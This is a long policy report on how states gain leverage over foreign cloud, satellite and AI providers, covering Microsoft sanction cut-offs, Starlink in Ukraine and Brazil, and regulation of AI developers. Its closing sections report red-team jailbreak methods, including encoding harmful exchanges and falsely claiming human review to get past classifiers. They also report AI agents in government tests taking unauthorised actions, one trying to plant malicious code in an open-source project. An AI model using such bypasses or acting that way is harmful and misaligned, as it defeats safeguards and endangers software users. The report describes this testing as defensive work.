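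In December 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with it in 2016. While the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress ended the dispute by passing the CLOUD Act on 23 March 2018. As ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains, American authorities can now demand data from any company under American jurisdiction, even if the company stores the data abroad. The company must have possession, custody or control of the data.

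The Act does not allow bulk collection. Investigators need a warrant or another legal order, and the company can contest it. Customers can also encrypt files with keys that only they hold, but this works best for archives, because a service ordinarily has to read a document to search it or feed it to an AI model.

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not. The question concerned data from the agency that buys for schools and town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. Carniaux said no such transfer had happened, and Microsoft said it would challenge a US demand for European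 data, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*. The testimony therefore established that Microsoft has a legal duty to comply with US demands, but not that it had disclosed any data.

### The Schrems rulings

European courts had more success than European customers in dealing with American surveillance law. EU law generally lets companies send personal data abroad only if it stays about as well protected as at home. In 2000 the European Commission accepted that American firms met this standard if they signed up to the Safe Harbour principles. After the Snowden disclosures, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook's transfers exposed Europeans to NSA surveillance.

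The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour on 6 October 2015. On 16 July 2020 it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, which more than 5,000 companies used. The judges found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no independent tribunal in which to challenge it.

The United States made some concessions in October 2022, when President Joe Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate, and created a review court for foreigners' complaints. The Commission approved a third arrangement in July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

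This is a rare case of a host state getting a firm's home state to change its rules on something as sensitive as espionage. The threat was credible because the judges did not have to weigh what an interruption would cost European businesses, and American companies had good reason to lobby for a settlement. But the concession came seven years after the first ruling, rests on a presidential order that a later president can revoke, and did not affect the CLOUD Act.

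### Four cut-offs

Until 2022, a provider's power to stop a service drew far less attention than its access to customers' data. Since then, a bank, a prosecutor, a refinery and a military unit have lost services.

| Customer | Who decided | How long | What restored service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | American suppliers, bound by US sanctions | Until the bank failed, 16 days after the sanctions | Nothing |
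| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Disputed: Microsoft or the court, because of US sanctions | Unclear | The prosecutor changed provider |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, interpreting EU sanctions | At most 12 days | Microsoft, just before a court hearing |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft, applying its own terms | No announced end | Nothing; the unit reportedly moved its data |

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch subsidiary of Russia's Alfa-Bank. The US Treasury sanctioned it on 6 April 2022, and Microsoft and other American suppliers withdrew. A Dutch court declared the bank bankrupt on 22 April, although it had not run out of money. The EU had sanctioned some of Alfa-Bank's owners but not the Amsterdam bank. It is hard to say how much the loss of software contributed, since other business partners were leaving too.

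The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and genocide. In 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email and that his bank accounts were frozen (*Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, published by PBS). Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

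Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ceased "services to the ICC", but his denial leaves open what happened to one person's account. A spokesperson had earlier said the company was in contact with the court throughout "the process that led to excluding the sanctioned official", according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Neither Microsoft nor the court has said publicly who disabled the account. Microsoft's lawyers later concluded that the company only provides a platform and that customers must decide which employees get access. This position protects Microsoft but may leave the customer with the legal risk.

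The personal sanctions affected much more than email. By autumn 2026 they covered thirteen judges and prosecutors, the ICC said. Judge Nicolas Guillou lost the use of Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon, according to IO+'s *Nieuwe Amerikaanse sancties ICC bedreigen Europese soevereiniteit* (2026). He told the Dutch programme EenVandaag that Expedia had cancelled a hotel booking in France twelve hours after accepting it (*Internationaal Strafhof staat onder zware Amerikaanse druk, maar zet door*, 2026). Three judges are suing the US government to overturn their sanctions, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

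Nayara Energy's dispute with Microsoft ended quickly. The Indian company, partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, has about 8% of India's refining capacity. The EU sanctioned its refinery on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft shut the company out of its email and data within days. Nayara complained that it had lost access despite "fully paid-up licences" (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the EU measures in a statement carried by S&P Global.

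Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored service by 30 July, before the judges heard the case. WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) quotes Nayara as crediting the court's intervention. Microsoft said only that it was discussing continuity of service with the EU, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). The timing suggests the lawsuit mattered, but the case ended without a contested ruling on whether a supplier may cut off a customer this way. Microsoft had more freedom than in The Hague because no American order required the cut, and it had thousands of employees and a large market in India to consider.

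In the Israeli case, no government asked Microsoft to act. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Microsoft reviewed its business records and found support for parts of the report. On 25 September, after months of employee protests, Smith announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud, and an Israeli official said the decision did no operational harm. Microsoft could enforce its safety rule against a state customer, but the customer could move the same activity to a competitor.

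### The court without Microsoft

On 31 October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source suite from a company owned by the German government. The change covers about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). By September 2026 the court had stopped using Microsoft's software and had paid staff months in advance, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

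The United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court on 9 October 2026, but it largely exempted office software, the loss of which the court had prepared for. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, lists a licence for telecommunications and enterprise software. American firms may keep supplying and maintaining such software with no end date, according to a *de Volkskrant* report relayed by Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). But a Finnish news agency reported in Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026) that the sanctions block Microsoft's office tools, which is hard to reconcile with the licence. The Treasury could also withdraw the licence, and the court's preparation would then matter a great deal.

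Payments are the more urgent problem. A six-month reprieve from the main sanctions runs out in April 2027, and EenVandaag reports that ABN AMRO, the Dutch bank that pays the court's salaries, may close its accounts. Using a European supplier doesn't guarantee service either. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had already dropped the court, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), whose headline attributes such departures to fear of American sanctions. Developers can't switch off open-source software, but someone still has to host it. A host with American customers, or a bank that needs dollars, has to choose between dropping a sanctioned client and risking American sanctions itself, as SWIFT did over Iran.

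Evidence is harder to move than email. In 2022 the court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract for RelativityOne, an American cloud system in which investigators store and search evidence. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* describes it as one part of a larger evidence project built with Microsoft's help. Even so, the court had not given in to the sanctions by late November 2026, when it was about to open the trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte.

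### Offices that moved, and offices that moved back

The largest current migration is in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which is moving about 30,000 employees to open-source software. In October 2025 it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email system. By December nearly 80% of its workstations outside the tax administration used LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office. The state expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off investment of €9 million.

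Denmark's digital ministry, a much smaller body, announced a similar change in June 2025 and planned to complete it that autumn. Its minister said staff could return to Microsoft if the switch proved too complicated. Copenhagen and Aarhus, Denmark's two largest cities, also announced plans to reduce their use of Microsoft products.

Munich is the main cautionary example for governments leaving Microsoft. By 2013 it had moved about 15,000 city computers to Linux, a free operating system, but in 2017 its council voted to return to Windows. Vili Lehdonvirta, a professor of technology policy at Aalto University, told the Finnish agency that other German municipalities had also reversed such decisions. He blamed poor compatibility with the Microsoft files everyone else uses and the effort of making separate programs work together. These problems ease as more organisations move, so they are worst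 for the first to do so.

Switching to other software protects the customer but puts little pressure on the provider. Microsoft has more than 400 million paying business users of its office suite, and the ICC and Schleswig-Holstein together account for fewer than 32,000 of them, about 0.008%. The EU still gets 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to a Commission and European Parliament figure cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to reduce this dependence.

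Microsoft did make promises when it faced the prospect of more customers leaving. In April 2025 Smith pledged that the company would go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud services. He also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it had to stop those services. The code would help customers cope with a cut-off if the partners had staff and data centres ready. The pledge to sue offers less protection, because customers could be offline during the case and Microsoft would still have to obey if it lost.

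## Starlink and X: one owner against two governments, 2022 to 2026

Ukraine's army has found no full replacement for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, in more than four years of war, whereas the International Criminal Court replaced Microsoft's office software in about a year. Elon Musk runs SpaceX and controls the social network X. In 2024 he lost a dispute over X with Brazil's Supreme Court, partly because Starlink kept money in Brazilian banks.

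### How SpaceX can limit a terminal

Starlink has about 11,000 satellites in low orbit. The user's terminal, a flat antenna small enough to carry, connects to whichever satellite is in view. The network has to know a terminal's location to aim a beam at it, and SpaceX's software can use that location to refuse service. SpaceX engineers can remotely cut off service in an area, admit only terminals on an approved list, or disconnect any terminal that moves faster than a set speed.

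### Ukraine's dependence, and who paid

The first Starlink terminals reached Ukraine on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports about 47,000 terminals there in December 2023 and 200,000 by autumn 2025, more than in any other European country. Ukrainian units use them to share intelligence and watch live drone video. One artilleryman said that with such a feed his unit could find a target and open fire within three to five minutes.

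SpaceX at first provided Starlink service to Ukraine free, while the United States, Poland and others paid for many of the terminals. In September 2022 it asked the Pentagon to take over the cost, which it put at nearly $400 million for the next year. Musk withdrew the request after the press reported it. On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract to buy the service for Ukraine.

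Poland also pays, about $50 million a year according to its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski. When Sikorski suggested in March 2025 that Poland might have to look for other suppliers, Musk replied that "there is no substitute for Starlink".

These arrangements kept Ukraine connected but gave it little to bargain with. If SpaceX broke its contract with the Pentagon, Ukraine could only ask the Pentagon to complain.

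### Crimea, Kherson and the minerals talks

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, and the drones lost their Starlink connection. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote in 2023 that Musk had ordered engineers to disable coverage there. Musk replied that coverage near Crimea had never been on, that he had refused an emergency request to activate it, and that activating it would have required government approval because of American sanctions. Isaacson accepted the correction. In both versions, Musk made the decision and Ukraine could not overrule it.

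A second episode that month is more serious but less certain. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink shut down over Russian-held areas as Ukrainian forces advanced in the Kherson region. According to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia*, three people said the order went to a senior SpaceX engineer in California. One dated it to 30 September 2022 and the others to around then, according to Insurance Journal (2025), which carried the Reuters report. All three believed Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation.

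Daily Asian Age (2025) reported that, according to five people, Ukrainians made panicked calls to the Pentagon during the outage and got few explanations. SpaceX called the Reuters account inaccurate. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson that November, so the outage at most delayed the advance.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, openly acknowledged some restrictions, saying that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized" and that the company had worked to limit its military use (Fortune, 2023). SpaceX built a separate service, Starshield, for government and military customers. In December 2024 news emerged of a Pentagon contract to move another 2,500 terminals in Ukraine onto Starshield.

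Washington could now use the service as leverage. In February 2025, American negotiators were seeking access to Ukraine's critical minerals, and President Volodymyr Zelensky had rejected their first proposal. Shalal and Roulette, in *Exclusive-US could cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink internet services over minerals*, cited three sources who said the Americans then raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. According to Ukrinform's *U.S. may cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink over minerals deal*, one source said Ukraine was told it faced "imminent shutoff" without a deal. Musk called the story false, and in March he promised never to switch off Ukraine's terminals or use them as a bargaining chip. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement on 30 April, on better terms than the first proposal. Ukraine also needed American weapons and intelligence, so nobody outside the talks can say how much the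 Starlink threat mattered.

### The Russian terminals

Ukraine got what it wanted from SpaceX quickly in early 2026. Starlink had never been officially sold in Russia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but Russian troops were using terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men. By late 2025 they were attaching the terminals to attack drones. A drone guided by satellite is hard to jam because its link does not depend on a radio signal from the ground.

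The Insider reported that by 31 January Starlink was blocking terminals that moved faster than 90 km/h. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist that would disconnect every unregistered terminal. Musk had already written on X that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to have worked, and asked whether SpaceX should do more (TechSpot reproduces the post). Ukrainian officials said that losing access soon affected Russian units.

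SpaceX gave up very little by agreeing, since it had no lawful Russian customers to lose. American sanctions also gave it a reason to agree. Ukraine could supply the list of legitimate users, which SpaceX could not easily compile alone.

Ukrainian drones were exempt from the speed limit because their terminals had access to Starshield, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The exemption therefore depended on a system that the US government owns and controls, as Musk described it that October.

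### The speed limits of October 2026

In the summer Zelensky asked President Donald Trump to let Ukraine use Starlink for strikes inside Russia, which Musk restricts. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump did not commit to it. By then the United States was pressing Ukraine to stop hitting Russian oil refineries, and on 9 October American envoys told Ukrainian officials in Miami that they were frustrated the strikes had continued.

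On 14 October Ukrainian drones began losing their Starshield connection above 160 km/h. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h before rising again. The 160 km/h limit alone halved the speed of some of the most-used drones, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). A drone that flies at 320 km/h needs about 38 minutes to reach a target 200 kilometres away. At half that speed it spends 75 minutes within reach of Russian guns. Interceptor drones were also too slow to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

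Oko Gora, which counts strikes from open sources, recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the previous month's daily average. One day's count is a rough measure, but a Ukrainian commander also said his unit alone lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

The accounts of who ordered the limits conflict:

- Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official replied that the president had made no such request.
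- Musk said that the US military or the president decides any limits on Starshield. He also accused Ukraine of using the civilian service for lethal attacks, against its terms, and said that SpaceX had closed this "loophole".
- CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes the decision to Musk.
- Trump denied giving the order and did not blame Musk. Vice President JD Vance hinted at coordination between the White House and Musk, while the secretaries of state and defence denied any involvement by the administration, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026).

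Ukraine regained full use on 24 October, and its defence minister credited "direct dialogue" with Washington. On 12 November Zelensky said the system was slow again. Ravid (2026), in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*, noted that Trump's envoys were meeting Vladimir Putin that day. SpaceX told Kyiv there was a technical issue. By 27 November the limits applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to a senior Ukrainian soldier quoted by Myronyshena (2026), in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. A technical fault would hardly follow the front line so closely, so a deliberate restriction seems much more likely, whoever imposed it.

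Ukraine could appeal to Washington and to the public, but it had no contract to enforce. Its best protection is to depend less on Starlink. Kuragina considers a mix of other communication channels and self-steering drones the most realistic option, because an independent satellite network would take years to build. NATO militaries are also looking for alternatives, according to Tucker and Lawrence's *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (2026).

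### Brazil, August to October 2024

Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court was investigating online attacks on the country's institutions, many by supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Moraes ordered X to block certain accounts. Musk called the order censorship, and X did not comply.

On 17 August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative, but the site stayed online. Brazilian law requires X to have a local representative, and on 28 August Moraes gave the company 24 hours to name one. X let the deadline pass. Moraes had meanwhile frozen Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to secure payment of X's fines, treating Musk's companies as a single economic group.

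On 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block X throughout Brazil, with a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who used a virtual private network to get round the ban. Starlink, a licensed internet provider in Brazil, told the telecoms regulator, Anatel, that it would not block X until the court unfroze its money. Officials warned that it could lose its licence, and on 3 September it agreed to comply, while calling the freeze illegal.

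Losing its licence would have cost Starlink far more than the freeze did, whereas blocking one website cost it next to nothing. Starlink had roughly 225,000 Brazilian customers, each paying about R$180 a month, for a total of almost R$490 million, or nearly $90 million, a year.

On 11 September Moraes ordered R$18.35 million (about $3.3 million) moved from the frozen accounts to the treasury, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). About R$11 million of it was Starlink's. Moraes then released the accounts but kept X blocked because it still had no representative and had not removed the content in question, according to Brito and Benedito's *Brazil top court lifts Starlink, X bank account freeze* (2024).

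On 18 September many Brazilians could use X again. An update had moved its traffic to internet addresses that it shared with other sites, so providers could not block X without blocking those too. X called this inadvertent. Moraes set a fine of R$5 million for each day X remained available, and it soon went offline again. The fine worked because the court had already shown that it could collect.

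X then gave way, naming a legal representative and blocking nine accounts under investigation, but Moraes insisted that it pay its fines first, according to JURIST's *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil* (2024). Further penalties had raised the total to R$28.6 million, about $5.2 million. X paid on 4 October but sent the money to the wrong bank account, and JURIST's *Brazil supreme court rules fine must reach correct account* (2024) reports that Moraes kept the block in place until the court had moved it. On 8 October Moraes lifted the ban, which had shut X out of its biggest Latin American market for 39 days.

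The freeze is the most questionable part of the court's method. Musk owned about 40% of SpaceX, so most of the money the court took from Starlink belonged in effect to shareholders who had no part in X's decisions. This objection is weaker now because SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company and the owner of X, in February 2026.

### Why Brazil won and Ukraine could mostly only ask

Brazil could do without X. Many users moved to rivals such as Bluesky within days, and nobody's safety depended on the site. Brazil's demands were also local and easy to meet, whereas Ukraine's requests, apart from the one about Russian terminals, involved US diplomacy and the risk of escalation with Russia.

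A country's share of Starlink's customers explains little of its leverage over the company. Brazil had about 6% of subscribers in 2024, and Ukraine's 200,000 terminals were about 1.5% of the total in 2026. Brazil's threat to revoke Starlink's licence worked because the company believed it. Ukraine could not have credibly made the same threat, because switching off its own army's terminals would have hurt Ukraine far more than SpaceX.

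After X closed its Brazilian office and withdrew its staff to escape the court, the court could still punish it because Starlink, which had the same owner, kept bank accounts and a licence in the country. These assets were much like the immovable mines in Vernon's obsolescing bargain. If an AI developer had no assets in the country, a court could only block its service, and the episode of 18 September shows how leaky a block can be.

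A host state that prevails over a foreign provider may still face retaliation from the provider's home state. The United States did not stop Brazil from suspending X in 2024, but in July 2025 the Trump administration imposed an extra 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods and sanctioned Moraes, citing both his orders to American platforms and the prosecution of Bolsonaro. Brazil's Supreme Court still convicted Bolsonaro that September, and Washington lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December.

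India bargained with Starlink before anyone there depended on it. Starlink began taking advance orders in India in 2021 without a licence, and refunded its customers after the government told it to stop that November. India could wait because it had cheap mobile internet and other satellite firms to license. It granted Starlink a licence in June 2025, after setting security rules that require satellite operators to keep Indian data in the country, allow lawful interception, and be able to cut service in chosen areas.

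| | Brazil and X, 2024 | Ukraine and Starlink, 2022 to 2026 | India and Starlink, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency of need | Low | Extreme | Low |
| Local assets to seize | Starlink's accounts | None worth the risk | Almost none |
| Substitutes | Other social networks | Partial | Mobile networks, other satellite firms |
| American stance | Retaliated a year later | Paid for service; reportedly ordered limits | Sought access for Starlink |
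| Outcome | X met the court's demands | Gained when SpaceX and Washington agreed | Starlink accepted the rules |

India had leverage over Starlink even though it had no Starlink money to freeze. A government can do without local assets if the provider still wants to enter the market and the country's people can wait for the service. American lobbying for Starlink may have sped up the licence, but India kept its conditions.

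Those conditions cover what SpaceX does in India. They do not bar Washington from ordering a slowdown there. If it did, India could fine SpaceX or revoke its licence but could not restore the signal. India would still be far better placed than Ukraine, because most Indians reach the internet without Starlink.

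## First attempts to steer foreign AI developers, 2023 to early 2026

India could set terms for Starlink in advance because SpaceX needed a licence. OpenAI needed no licence to release ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people in most countries could sign up immediately. Governments that wanted changes had to ask for them after their residents had started using the service, and at first they relied on laws written for other purposes.

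### Italy suspends ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT briefly let users see other people's chat and payment information. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, gave people too little information and failed to keep out children under 13. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) put the possible fine at €20 million or 4% of annual revenue.

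OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. On 11 April the Garante offered to lift the suspension on terms that it set out in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023):

- By 30 April, OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data in training and let people object, whether or not they used ChatGPT. It had to correct false output about a person or, if that was technically impossible, erase the data. It also had to ask Italian users their age.
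- By 15 May, it had to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.
- By 31 May, it had to submit a plan for verifying ages, and start carrying it out by the end of September.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks. OpenAI had published the notices and forms and added an age question that relied on whatever the user typed, but it had not changed the model. The Garante had asked for tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI gave the new objection form to users across the EU, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). It also let users everywhere keep their chats out of training, though it said it had begun work on this months before the Italian order.

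OpenAI later complained that the Garante's fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period, which implies that it earned well under €1 million there. On that revenue alone, OpenAI might have left Italy rather than pay to comply. But regulators in France, Spain and Germany were opening their own inquiries, and the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force in April. By satisfying Italy quickly, OpenAI reduced the risk of losing the whole European market, and it could use the same changes throughout Europe.

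### The fine and the Irish subsidiary

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). It held that OpenAI had trained its models without an adequate legal basis, had not notified it of the March 2023 leak, had no system for checking users' ages and had never run the information campaign as ordered. The campaign was due after ChatGPT reopened, so the Garante could no longer make lifting the suspension depend on it.

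The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. EU law gives a company with a base in one member state a single lead regulator for data processing that crosses borders. OpenAI had registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, and on 15 February 2024 Ireland's regulator told the company that it recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment. The court ruled that the Garante, which had not yet reached a final decision, should then have transferred the case to Ireland (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

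Other national regulators had already handed over their files, according to *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), an analysis by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm. When the court ruled, no other European regulator had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

A developer can therefore choose its main European privacy regulator by choosing where to register, even during an investigation. National authorities can still impose emergency measures for up to three months. That power resembles the one that got results in 2023, so Italy lost its fine in the ruling but kept some leverage. The Garante can also fine firms that have no recognised European base. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind the chatbot Character.AI €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

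Ireland's regulator had meanwhile influenced what firms trained their models on. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes two cases. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed in May 2025, with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on the model's output. In August 2024 the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot, and X agreed to stop permanently. These concessions affected the models only by removing some people's data, and neither required the companies to make a less capable model or test it more carefully.

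### Seoul promises and British testers

Britain tried to influence developers by agreement. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, it announced what is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and manipulation. The institute is not a regulator and cannot demand access to a model or block a release. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet let the institute test models before release.

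On 21 May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, setting out how it would measure severe risks and at what point they would become intolerable. Each also promised that if it could not keep risks below that point, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

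Publishing a framework was easy, and most of the signatories did it. By March 2025 the research group METR counted twelve companies with such documents, although some had joined after the Seoul summit. Google and OpenAI had published theirs before the summit, so Britain cannot take credit for all of them. The promise to stop has had less effect. Through early 2026 no signatory announced that it had abandoned a model because of it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to halt training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that pausing would achieve little if competitors carried on.

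UK AISI's testing brought more concrete changes. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI's testers unusually deep access from May 2025. They received prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that the testers could probe the others separately. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round and the testers tried again, until ChatGPT Agent came out in July and GPT-5 in August.

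The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including ways to get harmful content into or out of the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed the configuration and used the institute's jailbreaks to improve its monitoring system. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the safeguards. Developing those techniques set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

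Anthropic worked with UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on classifiers, the separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. Testers got past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content. They also found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, rather than patching only that flaw.

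Anthropic and OpenAI went further in response to British testers than Huawei had in response to British inspectors, when it repaired individual faults without changing how it wrote software. The two AI companies had good reasons to cooperate, because the testers gave them free expert help and the fixes protected products they sold worldwide. Both accounts come from the companies, and Anthropic's does not separate the British findings from the American ones. Neither company reported delaying a release because of what the testers found.

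A British minister told Parliament that by July 2026 UK AISI was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. CAISI had agreements with those three and with Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Deep access also carries risks. In late July 2026 UK AISI ran 122 tests with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, and AI agents took unauthorised actions in ten of them. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed and that the minister did not rule out making testing compulsory.

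### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised in Seoul to publish risk assessments and to explain whether outsiders, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing. It had made a similar pledge at the White House in 2023, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Google described the release as experimental, but had already given the model to all its free users. It published a short report after 22 days and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned external testers without naming them.

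On 29 August sixty British parliamentarians, including a former defence secretary, accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule and name its testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also told TIME that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, a detail it had previously declined to give.

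Google published safety results for its next major model, Gemini 3, on the day it launched in November 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted the improvement in his newsletter, thezvi. Google also announced that UK AISI had received early access to the model, and in December Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its research partnership with the institute. The letter may have helped, but Google had also faced criticism from researchers and journalists since April, and by November it had signed a European code that required such reports.

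The British government did not legislate in response to the complaint. Peter Kyle, later the minister responsible for AI, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" companies to share their safety tests. The government then delayed its AI bill, reportedly to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act put duties on the makers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 to help companies meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must convince the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, that it complies another way.

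The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, and asks their makers to do the following:

- write a safety framework, keep it up to date and give the AI Office the full text;
- assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation;
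- decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable, and hold back if a model exceeds it;
- protect the model weights against theft;
- send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale in the EU;
- report serious incidents, within two days in the gravest cases.

Companies must also use independent evaluators unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or unless they cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should be able to see a model's internal activations and reasoning and to use versions with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). British testers already had much of this access by agreement.

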